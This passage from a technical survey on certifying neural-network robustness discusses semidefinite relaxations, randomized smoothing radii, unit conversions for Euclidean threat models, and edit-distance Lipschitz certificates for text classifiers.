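Full semidefinite programs give some of the tightest bounds, so several groups have tried to make them faster or tighter for per-pixel limits. In *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*, Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio traced the relaxation's looseness to individual eigenvectors. A quadratic equation describes a ReLU exactly, and its matrix has at most one negative eigenvalue. The relaxation can violate the equation only through the corresponding eigenvector, so they add a linear constraint along it. Their method then splits the problem into smaller cases and can in principle reach the exact answer. They also cite a proof that the ordinary relaxation can be exact for one hidden layer but becomes loose for several.

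Earlier semidefinite certifiers solve a separate program for every rival class, which means 999 programs per image for ImageNet. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, need only one. They give each rival $j$ a variable $\beta_j$ that is 1 for the most dangerous rival and 0 for the others, and minimize

$$F_c(x+\delta)-\sum_{j\ne c}\beta_j\,F_j(x+\delta).$$

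The exact minimum of this expression equals the smallest margin over all rivals. The relaxation also allows fractional values of $\beta_j$, which could loosen the bound, so added constraints limit this. Every ReLU unit that can't switch within the allowed perturbations is also removed. Because the certificates cover boxes, their radii are not comparable with the Euclidean radii of SDP-CROWN.

Randomized smoothing doesn't analyse the network's weights at all. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the class that wins the most votes. Let $p>\tfrac12$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the class $c$, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise in each input entry. The voting classifier then returns $c$ for every input within a distance of

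$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The formula comes from the worst possible case, a network whose decision boundary is a flat plane. This is also a Lipschitz certificate, because $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$ is a 1-Lipschitz function of the input for any network. The noise provides the smoothness that other methods have to prove from the weights.

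Brau and colleagues point out that the method treats the network as a black box, so it also works for architectures without a useful Lipschitz bound, such as attention. But the guarantee is only probabilistic, because one estimates $p$ from a finite number of votes, and it applies to the voting classifier, not the original network.

Certifying a large radius takes many votes. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same class and we accept a 0.1% risk of a false certificate, we can conclude only that $p\ge0.99993$, which gives a radius of $3.8\sigma$. Certifying $5\sigma$ would take about 24 million unanimous votes. A 1-Lipschitz network needs only one run, and its certificate is certain apart from rounding.

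### Does a Euclidean ball describe the threat?

A certificate can pass all these tests and still cover the wrong set of changes. One simple check is the unit of the radius. If preprocessing divides pixel values by 0.25, a radius of 0.5 in the network's units is 0.125 in the original pixel scale. Murray's radius for the particle-physics data is in standardized units, so converting it to a change in a physical measurement requires each feature's standard deviation.

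Euclidean distance also doesn't match what people consider a small change to an image. If a white vertical stroke 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide moves one pixel to the side, 20 pixels turn black and 20 turn white. The perturbation has length $\sqrt{40}\approx6.3$, many times the radii in this section, although the digit is still the same. To cover such changes, Chiu and colleagues mention placing a generative network before the classifier and certifying a ball around the generator's input. The certificate then covers the images the generator can produce from that ball, which may not include the ones an attacker would use.

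The mismatch is worse for text. The certificates for transformers cover a ball around one word's vector, but most points in that ball do not correspond to any word. Inserting or deleting a word changes the number of vectors, so no ball around the original vectors contains the result.

Edit distance is closer to what an attacker can do. It counts the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. The margin rule still works if the Lipschitz constant measures how much the margin can change per edit. In 2025, Abad Rocamora and colleagues showed how to compute such constants for convolutional text classifiers and trained networks to keep the constants small. One run of the network then gives a certificate.

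A simplified convolutional classifier shows why the constant is finite. Suppose the network scores every group of three neighbouring characters, and each group contributes between $-0.1$ and $0.1$ to the margin. Replacing one character affects at most three groups, so it changes the margin by at most 0.6. Inserting a character removes up to two groups and creates up to three, so it changes the margin by at most 0.5. The same bound holds for a deletion. If the margin is 1.5, it is still at least 0.3 after any two edits, so the certificate covers every text within edit distance 2.

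Such a certificate covers real texts and includes changes of length. However, a single edit, such as changing "now" to "not", can reverse the meaning of a sentence and may change its correct class. In that case, a certificate that includes this edit proves that the classifier wrongly gives both sentences the same answer.
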